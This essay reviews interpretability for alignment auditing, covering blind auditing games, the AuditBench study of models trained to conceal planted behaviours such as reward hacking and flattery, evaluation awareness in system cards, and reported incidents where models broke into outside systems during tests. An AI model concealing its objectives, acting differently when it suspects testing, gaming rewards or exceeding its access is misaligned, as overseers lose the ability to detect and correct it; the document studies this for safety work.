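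If funders and reviewers reward only wins over methods that don't use the model's internals, they may end up with less understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not it explained anything. But researchers had spent years finding attractive features without testing them this way, and had little idea of what SAEs were good for. The comparisons at least showed them where to stop expecting an advantage.

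All these tests use concepts chosen in advance, which suits methods that learn from labelled examples. SAEs could still have an advantage elsewhere, because they can draw attention to something nobody thought to label, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data. Kantamneni and colleagues also found similar flaws in their datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly, but that probe still needed labels. A fairer test of SAEs would give researchers a model with a hidden problem without telling them what to look for.

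## Blind audits of models with a hidden objective

An auditing game comes close to that test. One team trains a model to pursue an aim and keeps the aim secret from other teams, who try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their model to be a reward hacker, meaning that it aimed for high scores in training without doing what the scores were supposed to measure, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

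A blind audit answers the storytelling complaint better than a test that researchers set for their own explanation. The team that proposed GPT-2's circuit for completing names also chose the sentences, the ablation and the score, and Miller and colleagues later showed how much the result depended on such choices. Auditors don't have that freedom because a separate team fixed the right answer before they started, so a convincing story about the wrong objective counts as a failure.

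But only the auditors' conclusion counts in the game, so a team that guesses the objective from the model's answers does as well as one that traces it through the activations. Marks and colleagues introduced user persona sampling, a tool that doesn't use the model's internals. The auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to reveal its objective when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

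To find out whether interpretability helps, researchers have to compare auditors who have a tool with auditors who don't, and four teams are too few for that. Even for the overall success rate, three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The same people also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each run with no memory of the last. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* questioned models in hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

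### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

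At first the models often confessed when asked, which a model with something serious to hide might not do. The researchers trained them in two ways not to confess. One method trained the model to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it wrote down ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

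| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion (the model continues raw text, without the chat format), plus a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, plus a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent writes the start of the model's answer), plus a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| One of the same three tools without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
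| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. Without it, the three best tools were no better than chatting with the audited model.

The five tools that used the model's internals did worse than these three, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and then by imitation, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The strongest were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and steering the model towards a confession. On models trained on conversations and then by imitation, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without internal tools. On the models trained with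 KTO, the internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The hardest group combined conversations with KTO. The average success rate there was only 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who tested only this group would have concluded that no tool helps, whereas tests on the first group alone would have suggested that looking inside the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like the models auditors will face in future, so they recommend testing on many kinds of model.

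SAEs helped little on any group, but they did help with one model that was sceptical about regulating AI only when specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. If the SAE had made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large in its favour would have been under 1 per cent. But the researchers could pick their example from 56 models, so how the agent used the features is better evidence than the success rates. The agent found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools that used a helper.

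No internal tool helped in another case, where some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent used persona sampling with a helper, the models generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the models responded to people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained by imitation.

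### Clues that the agent did not use

Some of the tools provided good evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, by contrast, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

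A tool can also help the agent find one behaviour but distract it from another. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but found a model's hidden concern for animals in 37 runs, down from 60.

These failures are due partly to the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a more capable one might need less help. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much a tool helped this auditor than of how much information the activations contain. The same would be true of results from a human team, and a developer choosing tools needs to know how much they help the auditors it has.

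A run counted as a success if one of the agent's ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model where none was planted. Testing it on such a model would provide a baseline, as random networks do for saliency maps. The results would need careful interpretation, because Llama has quirks of its own, and a report that looks like a false alarm may be correct.

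Behavioural tools have limits too. In a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The result doesn't show that examining the models' internals would have been enough.

### Why natural faults may be harder to find

In real models nobody has planted the fault, and auditors don't know whether there is one. They also lack an important clue that comes from the way researchers plant behaviours, which is usually a short burst of extra training on a narrow topic. Subtracting the original model's activations from the modified model's while both process ordinary, unrelated web pages can reveal that topic. In 2025, Minder and colleagues gave an agent access to such differences, and it identified the topic much more accurately than methods based on prompting did.

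When a fault arises naturally, there may be no version of the model that differs only in lacking it. Subtracting an earlier version would also pick up everything else the model had learned in between. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may therefore be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make it harder to audit than a model that developed the behaviour naturally. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined models that other researchers had released for testing interpretability tools. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, a term borrowed from biology.) In one pair, both models showed a planted quirk about 71 per cent of the time, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation and kept repeating itself. The researchers used the logit lens, which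 applies a model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to see which words they point to. It found words related to the quirk more often in the model that could still converse normally.

Across 19 models with three different quirks, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This alone doesn't show that damage to a model's knowledge made the lens work worse, because the models also differed in how their makers had trained them. A second comparison comes closer to showing this. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained the same rules into the original model by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most where retraining did most to restore the model's general abilities. Of the nine tools they tried, the logit lens is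 the one for which they report this link.

So a damaged model can make a tool look worse than it is, and a readable trace of the planting can make it look better. Checking only that the model shows the planted behaviour, as many earlier studies did, detects neither problem. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend also measuring general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, and how easily someone could tell the model's written reasoning and activations from the original's. If it scores badly, they move its weights part of the way back:

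W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted,

where q = 1 keeps the full planted behaviour and q = 0 removes it. A value in between may keep most of the behaviour with less of the damage.

They also planted faults that a medical model might plausibly pick up on its own, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. To confirm that the bias depends on the patient's sex, they compared how often the model gave the biased answer with and without that detail in the case description. Using plausible faults makes the test more realistic, but somebody still chose the bias and knows what it is.

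There is some evidence that methods developed on planted faults transfer to natural ones. The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also noticed behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including the model's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. The agent found these by talking to the model.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish a system card with most new models, describing the tests they ran. The clearest case of evidence from a model's internals changing a conclusion is still Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score on tests for misaligned behaviour until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

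In April 2026, Anthropic used several internal methods on Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a newsletter post about the system card, reports that in about 29 per cent of test sessions the activations indicated that the model recognised it was being tested but never said so, which someone reading only its written reasoning would have missed. The evidence came from a tool that puts activations into words, much like an activation oracle. The storytelling complaint applies literally to such tools, because a language model writes the explanation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the card, the output of one of the techniques may be made up, and only a concept that recurs across many positions in the text counts as solid evidence.

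Anthropic also searched the model's training for transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1 per cent, and found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". This threshold will always flag some transcripts, even in a model that does nothing wrong, so a flag alone is not evidence of misconduct. The method is useful if the flagged transcripts contain more real misconduct than the same number picked at random or by a keyword search.

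Anthropic's overall judgement later changed for a different reason. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because Claude models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems.

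Anthropic found the incidents by reading records of what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. The fourth incident dated from January but was not found until August. If an internal monitor had flagged it in January, that would have been a strong argument for interpretability.

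The card for Mythos 5.1 does include analyses of the model's internals, in a chapter on how far readers can rely on the rest of the alignment assessment. That is a sensible place for them, since such analyses have mainly helped by showing when a behavioural test is untrustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, still rated the risk as low.

The internal evidence became more worrying with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35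 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of transcripts, all of them among the 57 per cent in which the model did not act on a suspicion of being tested. If it would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in the remaining 43 per cent, the true rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8 per cent. If it behaved well in every one of those only because it suspected a test, the true rate is 44 per cent. The first would hardly alter anyone's view of the model and the second would stop its release. Researchers could narrow the range by suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

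The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 remained low. But he wrote that such judgements are still "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides without a stated threshold (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell whether internal evidence could change the risk rating.

### GPT-4o's flattery and METR's review

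In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became so flattering that the company had to correct it. Potts uses the case to illustrate what he considers the hardest-hitting criticism, that interpretability isn't helping with AI safety. He notes that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the problem, traced it to particular activations, or detected it early by monitoring the model's internals. He writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, it would have convinced him that the field could contribute to safety.

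His example of GPT-4o's flattery is a fair reply to anyone who thinks developers can't find or repair faults without interpretability. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults, because GPT-4o flattered users openly. Flattery is among the easiest behaviours to detect in AuditBench, where the agent reliably found it by chatting with the model, because a flattering model flatters almost everyone. Interpretability has most to offer when a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

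In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR examined how well a developer can rule out hidden misalignment. They agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to make the models well-behaved. They found the company's evidence much too weak to exclude misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect an increase in risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

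METR had reached a similar position about Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. It thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, though the report lists as a limitation that they may be better at this than the company believes. A few weeks later, the card for Mythos 5.1 described that model as among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. If this continues, developers will need another reason to think a model safe. Evidence from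 its internals is one of the few candidates, but METR's review suggests that developers don't have it yet.

### A warning before the fault appears

Researchers would provide stronger evidence if they predicted a fault in a deployed model from its internals before anyone saw the fault in the model's behaviour. They would also have to count their false alarms.

As a first step, a developer that keeps old versions of its models could give auditors ten of them, including a few later found to have a serious natural fault, without saying which. This would keep the main advantage of an auditing game, that someone knows the answer, while avoiding the traces left by planting a fault. Including sound versions would make it possible to measure how often the auditors raise a false alarm. The developer should choose faults that took months to notice, unlike GPT-4o's flattery, and auditors who have not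 read about them. Any AI agents used as auditors should have training data that ends before the faults were made public.

The full test would use predictions made before a model's release. One team with access to the model's internals would write down 20 warnings, and another team with the same budget but no such access would write 20 of its own. Each warning would have to name a situation, a behaviour and a minimum rate, because a warning like "may mislead users under pressure" will come true of almost any model. Six months later, judges who didn't know which team wrote each warning would check them against records of the model's use. Suppose 8 of the first team's warnings had come true and only 2 of the second's. If internal access gave no advantage, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the first team would be about 3 per cent. The judges would also list the serious faults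 that neither team had foreseen.

A developer that believed a warning would want to fix the fault before release, and should. It could still test the prediction by keeping an unrepaired copy and running it in an environment where it could do no harm.

The records would have to be large enough to contain rare failures. If a team correctly predicts that a failure occurs once in 100 million conversations, 481 million conversations would have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. Anthropic has already searched that many transcripts once.
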